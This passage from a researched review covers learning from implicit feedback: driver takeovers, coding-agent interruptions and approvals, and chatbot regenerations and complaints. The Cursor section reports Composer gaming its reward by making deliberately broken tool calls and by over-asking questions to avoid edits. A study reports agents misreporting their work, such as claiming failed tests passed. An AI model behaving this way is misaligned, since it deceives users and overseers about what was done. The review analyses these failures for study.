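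A better test of that is whether drivers intervene less. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, real drivers used a system that adapted to their earlier pedal and speed inputs. They spent significantly less of the driving time on each kind of intervention than with a system that didn't adapt, though they still intervened after two rounds of learning. The measure excludes any speed adjustment that the system had already learned to make, which is reasonable if the driver still wants it, but may miss cases where the driver has changed their mind.

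### Discarding takeovers that seem to have no cause

Ren and colleagues penalize the seconds before every takeover, whatever the driver's reason. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, first try to remove *casual* takeovers, which are those not caused by a failure of the driving policy. They look for an event that the policy hadn't encountered in training, such as a pedestrian who speeds up when most would give way.

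A model trained on the movements of road users in the policy's training history generates 1,000 predictions of where each road user will be one second later. If the estimated probability of the real position is below 0.01%, the method counts the movement as unfamiliar. It searches back from the takeover to find when the unfamiliar behaviour began. If it finds no unfamiliar behaviour, it labels the takeover casual and discards it.

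*DTCCL* (2025), a method for self-driving buses, does the opposite and treats each disengagement as a high-value sample of how the human's action differed from the policy's. Under that rule, if a driver takes over to pull into a lay-by for personal reasons, the bus is trained to stop there.

Zhou and colleagues report that their filter correctly found nothing unfamiliar in 92.5% of 2,400 frames of ordinary driving, and in 99.7% when it considered only road users within 20 metres. They also tested it on takeovers caused by faulty perception, in which a simulated car failed to detect rubbish on the road and a program that could detect the rubbish stopped the car. The filter correctly found no fault with the driving policy in 94.7% of 600 frames.

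However, the ordinary frames came from moments when nobody intervened, which the researchers assumed would look like casual takeovers. Both figures measure how often the filter avoids a false alarm. The paper doesn't give a rate for detecting real failures, but it describes examples in which the filter found the right road user and moment.

The filter is likely to miss failures in familiar scenes. Suppose a policy passed thousands of cyclists at 80 centimetres during training, and its reward function never penalised this. On the road, it starts to pass another the same way, and the supervisor brakes. Because the cyclist was riding steadily and the scene was familiar, the filter discards the takeover as casual, and the car keeps passing cyclists at 80 centimetres. The same would happen if the car missed a turning in normal traffic, and navigation was the largest category in Ren and colleagues'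 logs.

This problem could be hard to notice. Suppose that out of 1,000 takeovers, 400 follow an unfamiliar event, 200 follow a policy failure in a familiar scene, and 400 are casual. The filter detects all the unfamiliar events but also wrongly flags 7.5% of the other takeovers as unfamiliar. It keeps 445 takeovers, of which only 30 are casual, so the training data look clean. But it discards 185 of the 200 failures in familiar scenes, which are a third of all the takeovers it discards. A designer would have to review a sample of the discarded takeovers to notice.

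The policy could also learn the most about preference from those 185 takeovers. Almost everyone wants the car to stop when a pedestrian runs into the road, but a takeover may be the only sign that a particular supervisor wants the car to leave more room when it passes a cyclist.

For the takeovers it keeps, DRARL builds a simulation around the unfamiliar event. In some training episodes, the pedestrian runs out as recorded. In others, the simulator controls the pedestrian from the moment the unfamiliar behaviour began, so the pedestrian may not run out at all. The policy therefore learns to handle the event without becoming too cautious around every pedestrian.

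Zhou and colleagues rebuilt 200 real takeovers in a simulator, half with a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and half with a vehicle cutting in. They trained on fewer than 5% of each kind.

| Training method | Rushing across: passed / collided | Cutting in: passed / collided |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded scene | 55% / 45% | 58% / 42% |
| Same as DRARL, with a random starting moment | 49% / 12% | 50% / 35% |
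| DRARL | 82% / 0% | 81% / 6% |

The car got stuck in the remaining runs, including 18% of DRARL's runs with someone rushing across, so DRARL was still sometimes too cautious. When the researchers started the simulation from the takeover, the policy hardly improved. Starting earlier helped, but starting as early as possible wasn't best. This supports Ren and colleagues' decision to look for the mistake before the takeover, though they use the same six seconds every time, while a search for unfamiliar behaviour finds a different starting point in each case.

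In the original events, drivers took over from a robotaxi's software, but the tests used a different policy, which the researchers had trained in the simulator. The results therefore show that a policy can learn from rebuilt events, but they do not show that the filter correctly identified why the drivers intervened.

### Takeovers by a scripted expert

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of unclear human motives by using a program as the supervisor. The program runs alongside a learned policy in a driving simulator and has direct access to the exact positions and speeds of other road users. It takes over if it predicts a collision or if its steering command differs from the policy's by more than a fixed amount, then keeps control for two seconds.

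Training then has two stages. The policy first learns to imitate the program's actions, using the new takeovers and all the earlier data. It then learns to prefer the program's action to its own most likely one, using only the latest takeovers. Once the program's action is the policy's most likely one in a given situation, the second stage stops changing the policy there. The researchers repeat the cycle with takeovers from the newly trained policy.

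The second stage is useful because imitation makes the right action more likely without specifically discouraging the wrong one. The policy initially completed 25% of 220 test routes on time and without violations. After one cycle, it completed 30% with imitation alone, 33% with preferences alone and 35% with both. Using both completed only about four more routes than using preferences alone.

The success rate reached 41% after four cycles, compared with 83% for the program itself, and a fifth cycle didn't raise it. The number of takeover samples had also levelled off, at about 6,000 per cycle after the first. Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the underlying model, which could detect traffic lights but couldn't explicitly recognise whether they were red or green. Without that information, the model can't easily learn to respond to the lights, even with more corrections at junctions.

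These results show that the learning method can use corrections from a consistent, well-informed supervisor, but they don't show when people take over or what people care about. The program doesn't get distracted or take over to make an unplanned stop. But it can take over on a safe course because it would have steered differently, and it would not take over during a close pass that needed no change in steering and carried no predicted risk of collision. A person might do the opposite in both cases. Because each takeover lasts a fixed two seconds, the data also don't show when a person would have felt comfortable handing back control.

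Ren and colleagues' tests give some indication of how the preference stage might work with real drivers. They modelled one version of their method on TakeAD, treating the recorded takeover path as the preferred one. It passed 76% of scenes, compared with 81% for the full method. One likely reason for the gap is that a person's recorded path includes a delay, whereas the program responds as soon as its condition holds. The comparison used the preferences to train a scorer, so it isn't a direct test of TakeAD on human data.

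### What companies say about using interventions

All three studies have authors with ties to companies. One corresponding author on Ren and colleagues' paper has an email address at the carmaker Changan, two DRARL authors also work for the ride-hailing company Didi, and four TakeAD authors work for Chongqing Chang'an Technology, a Changan subsidiary or affiliate. The papers report experiments but don't establish that the companies' cars use any of these methods.

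*Learned urban driving* (2019), by the British company Wayve, says the company could use a safety driver's intervention as a negative signal and the driver's corrective action as an example to imitate. In an early demonstration, a car learned to follow a lane with takeovers as its only feedback. *Is there a better way for autonomous cars to learn to drive?*, an article by the law firm Osborne Clarke, puts the training time at 15 to 20 minutes.

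The urban driving system in Wayve's 2019 post learned from 30 hours of human driving and didn't train on interventions, although the company wrote that a robust system would need to learn from both. Wayve instead used interventions to measure performance, and found that the intervention rate was strongly related to the amount of training data.

Osborne Clarke also quotes a more ambitious forecast by Wayve, which used hypothetical numbers. A fleet that started at 95% of a human driver's quality might reach 99% after a month of learning from takeovers, and perhaps exceed human drivers after a few months. As the car improved, takeovers would become rarer, and a growing share of its remaining errors would probably be ones that supervisors tend to miss.

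Waymo evaluates safety by simulating what its cars would have done after a takeover, as described earlier. Its paper *Imitation Is Not Enough* describes a training method that combines imitation with reinforcement learning, using simple rewards and more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. Waymo reports that this made driving substantially safer and more reliable than imitation alone. The comparison tests the effect of adding reinforcement learning to imitation, so it isn't evidence about the value of takeovers.

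Tesla collects feedback on takeovers from ordinary customers. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. The owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, says drivers can override the system whenever they are "uncomfortable or uncertain" about what it is going to do. A takeover may therefore reflect a driver's doubt about a planned action that was safe.

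In release notes for an earlier version of its driving software, quoted by Teslarati, Tesla told drivers they could send a voice message after an intervention "to help improve Autopilot". Since spring 2026, drivers have had to give a reason for intervening. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) shows the screen where they choose Navigation, Preference, Discomfort or Critical, or leave a voice note instead.

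These categories could resolve some of the ambiguity in a takeover log. A learner could give little weight to the car's braking or steering when the driver chose "Navigation", and treat "Preference" as taste rather than a safety fault. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* presents the labels as a cleaner training signal for Tesla, but this is the news site's own explanation of the change, and the article reports no measured improvement.

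Electrek also reports that several drivers tap an answer at random to clear the screen, and that an empty voice note has the same effect. Even a minority of random answers could make the rarest category unreliable. Suppose 10% of takeovers are critical, and drivers answer at random after 30% of takeovers of every kind. They would then choose "Critical" for 14.5% of takeovers, but only about half of those would be critical. Tesla could check some of the labels against the recordings, since a driver who chose "Critical" after a light touch of the brake on an empty road may only have wanted to clear the screen.

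Drives on which the driver never switched the system on produce no takeovers to label. In *Article 39*, a safety submission for European approval, Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which may affect when drivers choose to use the system. If many drivers turn the system off before it snows, a takeover log will contain few corrections for snow, even though they may have turned it off because they don't trust the car in those conditions.

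## Interruptions and approvals of coding and web agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands for its user. The log records when the user interrupts the agent and, if it asks permission to run a command, whether the user approves or refuses. Programmers who stop an agent often type a message straight afterwards, so the log may already contain the kind of explanation that Tesla has to ask its drivers for.

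Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses interruptions and approvals in Claude Code, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. It counts interruptions by turn. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

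### Why experienced users interrupt more

Experienced users interrupt the agent almost twice as often as less experienced users, so a learner that judged the agent by its interruption rate would rate its performance much lower for them. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. A user who approves each action in advance can refuse a bad command at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt, while a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt to stop the same command.

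Turns without prompts may also contain more actions, which gives the user more chances to interrupt. Suppose the user has a 0.5% chance of interrupting at each action. The chance of an interruption is then 4.9% in a turn of 10 actions and 9.1% in a turn of 19, even though the agent's actions are equally good in both.

The change in settings probably doesn't explain the whole increase. For it to do so, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with prompts and 21% in sessions without them, assuming both kinds of session had the same number of turns. Anthropic doesn't report the two rates separately, but that would be a very wide gap. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks and notice sooner when the agent needs help.

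Experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which makes it less likely that they had just stopped paying attention. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and interventions per session can also fall because sessions get shorter.

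### What people say they stopped it for

Anthropic had Claude examine 500,000 interruptions with the surrounding conversation, and group similar reasons for interrupting. Staff then merged some groups and edited their names. Privacy rules prevented them from reading the underlying sessions to check the results.

| Reason for the interruption | Share | Does it express disapproval? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Sometimes |
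| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Yes, though perhaps not of its latest action |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% | No |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | No |
| Not listed | 32% | Unknown |

A learner that treated every interruption as disapproval would mislabel at least 19% of them, the total for the three reasons marked "No". A user who stops the agent to test its code by hand may be happy with the code. If the learner penalised the agent's latest action, as *RLIF* does, it might also be wrong about the 17% of cases where the agent was slow or excessive. For example, a program may hang because it is waiting for a server, even though the agent's latest action was right.

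The largest group includes both objections and new information. A user who writes "that's the wrong file" is objecting to what the agent did, while one who writes "the test server moved yesterday" may be telling the agent something it couldn't have known. The labelling instructions in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents, don't count such new information as pushback. They do count stopping the agent before it finishes, but Anthropic's figures suggest that this is often wrong.

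Anthropic says its list of reasons isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't describe the missing 32%. The learner's error rate would stay at 19% if all of those interruptions were objections and rise to 51% if none were. It would reach 83% if the largest group also consisted entirely of new information. The study doesn't break the reasons down by user experience either, so it can't show whether the extra interruptions by experienced users were mostly corrections.

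People supervising web agents also step in without disapproving, as with the captchas in Guo and colleagues' study.

### Coding sessions outside the company

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users in this dataset interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. The dataset probably misses some interruptions, because a programmer who abandons the agent's work entirely doesn't publish that session. About 16% of the sessions come from a single project, run by the company that makes the logging tool.

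Users objected after a turn had ended about ten times as often as they interrupted one. After roughly 46% of turns, users sent a message that a language model classified as a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work. A learner that used only interruptions would miss all of these objections.

That 46% is uncertain. Baumann and colleagues checked the model against human judgements of 100 messages, and it was right about whether a message was pushback 79% of the time. If the same error rate applies to the whole dataset, the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 67%, depending on whether the errors are mostly false alarms or misses. The model's instructions also count a change of requirements as a correction, but a programmer who writes "actually, let's do X instead" may have no complaint about the agent's work.

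Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied what such messages were about in 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from *SWE-chat*, so the two studies aren't fully independent. A language model first extracted 29,896 episodes in which a developer seemed to object to the agent's behaviour. A second model pass rejected 46% of them as unsupported by the conversation. In some of the rejected episodes, the first pass had flagged behaviour as wrong although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's categories, which also come from a model's reading of conversations.

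In the remaining 16,118 episodes, the agent had most often broken an explicit instruction (38%), misread what the developer wanted (27%) or misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a failed test had passed (23%). An episode could have more than one label. Tang and colleagues attributed 15% of episodes to vague or inconsistent instructions, and couldn't determine the cause of 27%. Human experts agreed on the cause only 65% of the time.

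The logs also omit faults that developers fixed without comment. Tang and colleagues expect the logs to miss small coding errors more often than violations of instructions, because correcting a line of code is easier than explaining the mistake to the agent. A learner trained on these messages might therefore follow instructions closely but keep making minor errors that its users fix themselves.

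The agent's mistakes are more prominent in developers' accounts than in Anthropic's table. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the agent and intervened when needed. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Respondents could give several reasons, so these are percentages of people, not of interruptions. People may also be more likely to remember stopping an agent because it misunderstood them than because they had enough help.

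### Approved commands and rejected plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post on replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. But most commands are harmless, and careful users would approve those too.

The approval rate alone isn't enough to determine which of these explanations is right. If users refused exactly the commands they objected to, they would object to 3% of commands, and every approval would be sincere. If they caught only 13.6% of objectionable commands, the rate at which the paid testers described earlier caught a planted dangerous one, they would object to about 22% of commands but approve 19% anyway. About one approval in five would then be for a command they didn't want. The 22% estimate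 is probably too high for ordinary work, but the approval rate doesn't rule it out.

An answer that is almost always the same can't carry much information. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the result of a fair coin toss. A response to a permission prompt is "no" 3% of the time and carries at most 0.19 bits, while a response to a plan is "no" 39% of the time and carries at most 0.96. A response to a plan can therefore give a learner up to five times as much information. These are upper limits, because a user who answers without reading conveys nothing about the plan or the command.

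Anthropic suggests that users scrutinise plans more closely, but the difference may arise simply because a plan contains many decisions and a user may reject the whole plan over one of them. If a plan contained 16 independent decisions and users objected to each with a probability of 3%, they would reject 39% of plans without being any more careful. The learner also couldn't tell from the rejection alone which decision the user objected to.

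Baumann and colleagues found another sign that people object at this stage. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to finish planning and move on to the work, though that step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Objecting then wastes little work, because the agent hasn't changed any code yet.

Many approvals never involve a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting certain shell commands run without one. Most of those rules were broad, such as allowing anything that starts with "python", which permits programs the user has never seen. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In those sessions, the fact that a command ran shows only that the user had accepted a general risk, perhaps weeks earlier.

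Even a sincere approval may cover less than a learner assumes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an automatic check wrongly allowed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the examined misses, the check had identified the danger but mistaken an earlier statement for consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Approving an action once doesn't give general permission for similar ones either.

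On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic checks the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. Logs from these users will contain fewer approvals and refusals. If these users interrupt more often, the cause could be the new settings rather than a change in the agent.

### Training on what users accept

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its autocomplete model, Tab, on records of which suggestions users accept and reject. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases new versions of Tab throughout the day so that it can train on reactions to a recent model.

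In September 2025, Cursor announced a new model that made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures suggest that users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 25, but they would dismiss only 54 instead of 75. This benefits users, though more by withholding poor suggestions than by making additional good ones.

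Acceptance also depends on timing. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a two-month test in which delaying suggestions according to feedback raised acceptance from 4.9% to 18.6%. A learner that ignored timing could mistake a rejection caused by bad timing for evidence of bad code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports the number of accepted and retained characters alongside the acceptance rate, which helps show whether a model is contributing more code or only making fewer suggestions.

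By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar approach for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model according to the rewards.
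4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

In a comparison Cursor ran with real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor doesn't report the number of users or the margin of error, or say whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes.

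Composer twice learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. In one case, Cursor had discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

Suppose a hypothetical reward function gives an agent 1 if the user keeps its edit and −1 if the user rejects it, and the agent has a 30% chance of success on a hard task. Trying earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call is discarded and so in effect earns 0. The agent therefore has an incentive to make broken calls on hard tasks. The examples Cursor discarded were another case of data missing not at random. Cursor remedied this by treating broken calls as negative examples. If each one earns −1, trying becomes the better choice.

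The second problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The simulated lander that stayed in the air showed the same kind of avoidance. Questions are often useful, especially when instructions are vague, but the reward never gave the agent a reason to stop asking. Jackson and colleagues say editing rates would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the change because it was monitoring how often the agent edited code, and then altered the reward function, though the post doesn't explain how.

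Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be exposed when real people are trying to get work done, because they complain about it. But users can only complain about faults they notice, and *SWE-chat* suggests that they miss some. When agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65% of the lines they produced survived, compared with 56% when people and agents wrote it together. Yet the agent-written commits introduced about three times as many security flaws per line, according to an automated scanner. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate may reflect less careful checking. A reward for edits that stay in the code could therefore favour code that nobody has examined.

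Most of Composer's interactions are short enough for users to respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result. Complaints will also be harder to trace to their causes. If a user rejects three hours of work after 200 tool calls, the training system has to identify which calls led to the rejection.

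## Regenerated answers and abandoned chats

A programmer's repository shows whether an agent's code was kept, but there is usually no record of whether someone used a recipe or birthday message from a chat assistant. The log contains only the conversation and a few actions, which may include stopping an answer midway, pressing a button to get a new one, rephrasing the request, or leaving. Users may do any of these after a bad answer, but they may also have other reasons.

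| What the user does | Bad answer | Curious about variants | Changed question | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the answer midway | It was going wrong | Wants to see another version sooner | Noticed a mistake in the request | Has already read the part they needed |
| Asks for a new answer | Hopes for a better one | Wants several slogans to choose from | Unlikely, since the request stays the same | Has a usable answer and wants a spare |
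| Rephrases the request | The answer missed the point | Wants to see what other wording produces | Now wants something different | Is adapting a good answer to a second case |
| Leaves | Has given up | Is trying another assistant | Has started a new chat | Has finished |

Some evidence suggests that stopping an answer early is a bad sign. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses people's gaze and mouse movements to predict which answers they prefer, and finds that people tend to finish reading the ones they like. But someone who asks for the capital of Australia may stop the answer at "Canberra" because they have what they need. Many interruptions of coding agents don't express disapproval either. In both cases, the user's next message may give the reason.

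### Leaving because the answer worked

Web-search researchers faced the same problem years earlier. They used the term abandonment for a search followed by no clicks, and they generally counted it as a failure. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) defines a *good abandonment* as one where the results page itself met the person's need, so they had no reason to click or refine the query. For example, someone who searches for tomorrow's weather and sees the forecast above the links will leave at once.

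Good abandonment became more important as search engines began to show answers as well as links. *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) describes predicting good abandonment as a hard problem. A chat assistant nearly always answers directly, so a user who leaves without doing anything else may have got what they came for.

Leaving can even be evidence that an answer was good. Suppose 80% of an assistant's answers are good, and users leave straight after 90% of the good ones. They leave straight after only 50% of the bad ones, because they complain about the rest. When a user leaves, the probability that the answer was good then rises from 80% to 88%. If users instead leave straight after 95% of the bad answers, it falls slightly, to 79%. A learner therefore has to know how often dissatisfied users complain before leaving in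 order to interpret a departure.

Other actions, such as copying an answer, can also help show what users prefer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) models copying as depending on both whether the user likes the answer and whether they take the trouble to act, so a user who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it.

### What a request for another answer compares

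When a user asks for a new answer, they have seen only the first one. They are comparing it with the answer they hope to get next, which the log doesn't record.

Let r₁ be the first answer's value to the user, r₂ the unknown value of the next one, and c the cost of waiting for it and reading it. If the new answer replaces the first for good, a rational user asks for it only when

E[r₂] − c > r₁

If the first answer stays available, the user can keep the better of the two, and the condition becomes

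E[max(r₂ − r₁, 0)] > c

Suppose a shopkeeper asks for a slogan and gets one worth 7 out of 10. The next is equally likely to be worth 4, 7 or 10, which averages 7, so the shopkeeper has no reason to give up the first slogan for it. But if the first stays available, a second slogan adds 3 a third of the time and changes nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 1. The shopkeeper should ask for it if that gain outweighs the wait. Similarly, waiting was worthwhile in the off-switch game because the person could allow a good action and stop a bad one. A learner that marked the first slogan as bad because the shopkeeper asked for another would be wrong, since the first was as good as the assistant's average.

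The second answer makes a real comparison possible, depending on what the user does next:

- If the user goes back to the first answer after reading both, r₁ is probably higher than r₂.
- If the user continues from the second answer, r₂ is probably higher, but this evidence is weaker if the screen shows the newest answer by default.
- If the user asks for a third answer, neither of the first two met the user's hopes, and the log doesn't show which was better.

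Suppose the second answer is shown by default and half of users prefer each answer. Everyone who prefers the second continues from it, but only 40% of those who prefer the first go back to it. Then 80% of users continue from the second answer, although only 62.5% of those users prefer it.

How an answer appears on screen can also affect the comparison. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes votes between pairs of answers, where one appeared gradually and the other, a stored answer, appeared all at once. The stored answer won 22% of 474 decisive votes, and the gap remained after adjusting for the prompt. If a product showed a stored first answer instantly and the second gradually, some users might choose the second because of how it appeared.

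### Two early experiments

Two 2023 studies trained social chatbots on this kind of behaviour. People use social chatbots more for conversation than for answers, so it was more reasonable to treat a continued conversation as a success.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers trained small reward models on millions of rows of user data. One model predicted whether the user would keep talking after a response, another whether the user would accept the response without asking for a new one (a "retry"), and a third whether both would happen. For each reply, the chatbot generated several candidate responses and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

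Each version was tested on a separate group of new users for thirty days. The table shows the change relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| Reward model's target | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Predicting retries barely lengthened conversations, but it raised the number of users who came back by about twice as much as predicting continuation did. Oddly, it didn't reduce retries any more than the other targets did. The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 percentage points, so the combined target's lead over the retry target could be due to chance. The results are also the company's own, and the paper still has the placeholder "X%" where some figures should be.

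Labelling answers by whether the user kept talking is flawed because every conversation ends. In the simplest version, the last response of each conversation counts as a failure, however well the conversation went. Conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, average 2.54 turns, so this rule would mark 39% of the answers as failures. Conversation length also depends on things other than the response. Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

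In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million responses from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had put online. They trained classifiers to predict whether the user would reply, write a long reply or write a joyful one. For each signal, the chatbot wrote 20 candidate responses and the classifier picked one. Paid workers then compared the chosen responses with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked them for undesirable behaviour. "Lead" in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen response won minus the percentage it lost.

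| Signal | Lead over original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17% | 9% |
| User replies | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply has at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| Reply is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing responses that would get a reply made the chatbot more controversial and no better liked. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have provoked people into answering, and they acknowledge that a long reply can be a tirade. Using the joy signal made the chatbot less controversial, though they note that this could also steer it away from serious subjects. The percentages move in steps of half a point, so each version probably had about 200 responses. The rise from 17% to 24.5% would then be about 15 responses, so its exact size is uncertain.

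### Finding dissatisfaction in the next message

In more recent studies, researchers look more closely at what users write next, because language models can now classify those messages in bulk. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat. Excluding the first message of each conversation, about 55% were new requests, 36% were further attempts at the same request with some feedback, 7% repeated the request without adding anything, and 2% expressed praise.

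*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found less feedback in the same collection. A language model classed 17% of 10,000 sampled follow-up messages as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. The gap probably comes mostly from different definitions of feedback, since Jin and colleagues count any added clarification.

Studies can interpret the same message in opposite ways. Jin and colleagues give "Could you provide more details?" as an example of dissatisfaction, while *WildReward* treats relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement and therefore as positive feedback. Either reading may be right for a particular user, but a learner that always applied the same one would sometimes reward answers that users disliked or penalize answers that interested them.

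The detectors range from word lists to large language models. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) subtracts a point for words such as "incorrect" or "redo", and gives the message less weight if the subject seems to have changed. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-4 nine criteria for satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine for dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) prompts the smaller GPT-4o-mini with examples of different kinds of feedback, including rephrased requests.

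The researchers checked the two GPT-based detectors against labels from people who read someone else's conversation and can misjudge how the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The table shows how well the detectors did.

| Detector | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
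| Shi and colleagues: GPT-4 with 18 criteria | Human experts | Agreement of 0.69 for satisfaction, 0.50 for dissatisfaction |
| Liu and colleagues: GPT-4o-mini with examples | Researchers' labels | Found 36% of feedback; 61% of its detections were right |
| Saito and colleagues: small fine-tuned model | Users' own labels | Score of 33%, against 18% for guessing |
| Saito and colleagues: GPT-5.1 | Users' own labels | Score of 26%, against 18% for guessing |

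Shi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By this measure, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. At the rates Liu and colleagues reported, their detector would find 36 of every 100 messages containing feedback and wrongly flag about 23 others. It found 69% when tested on short extracts that always contained feedback.

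The last two rows give the average precision of the detector's warnings as it becomes less strict. The small model scored 33% when it read only the user's next message and 32% when it read only the assistant's answer, so the user's reaction added almost nothing. GPT-5.1 gained more from the reaction, but it could mistake an abrupt change of subject for dissatisfaction. The data contained only 107 conversations and about 150 dissatisfied messages, so a larger collection might give better results. Even a detector that matches an outside reader's judgement fairly well can be a poor guide to what the user felt.

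### Turning complaints into training data

Once a detector has found a complaint, a developer can use it to build a preference pair. Shi and colleagues treat the answer that drew the complaint as the worse one. GPT-4 summarises what the user seems to want, then writes a new answer to serve as the better one. They built 20,281 such pairs from WildChat. *DRIFT* (2025) builds on the same data and trains on dissatisfied turns because they are more common, with 10,467 dissatisfied conversations against 4,378 satisfied ones.

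Jin and colleagues also pair the original answer with a rewrite, and discard rewrites that a reward model scores below the original. In all these pairs, the user saw the first answer but not the rewrite. A complaint describes what the user hoped for, which a click on the regenerate button doesn't. But if the rewrite is based on a misreading of the complaint, the user can't reject it.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that needs neither a rewrite nor a separate detector. In its example, a user wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and the assistant answers yes but adds a few words. The user objects that they asked for yes or no only. The method goes back over the original answer and calculates, for each word,

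log π(word | request, complaint, earlier words) − log π(word | request, earlier words)

where π is the probability the model gives the word. Training discourages words that the complaint makes less likely and encourages those it makes more likely. If the complaint lowered the probability of continuing after "yes" from 50% to 5%, that continuation would score about −2.3, while "yes" itself might score close to zero. An unrelated new question should change the probabilities little, so it should have little effect on training. The method does rely on the model to interpret the complaint correctly.

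Researchers disagree about whether such training helps. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes not. They then trained two smaller models on the results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, models trained on answers written with the complaint did better in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, they did worse in all four, and in the worst case the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

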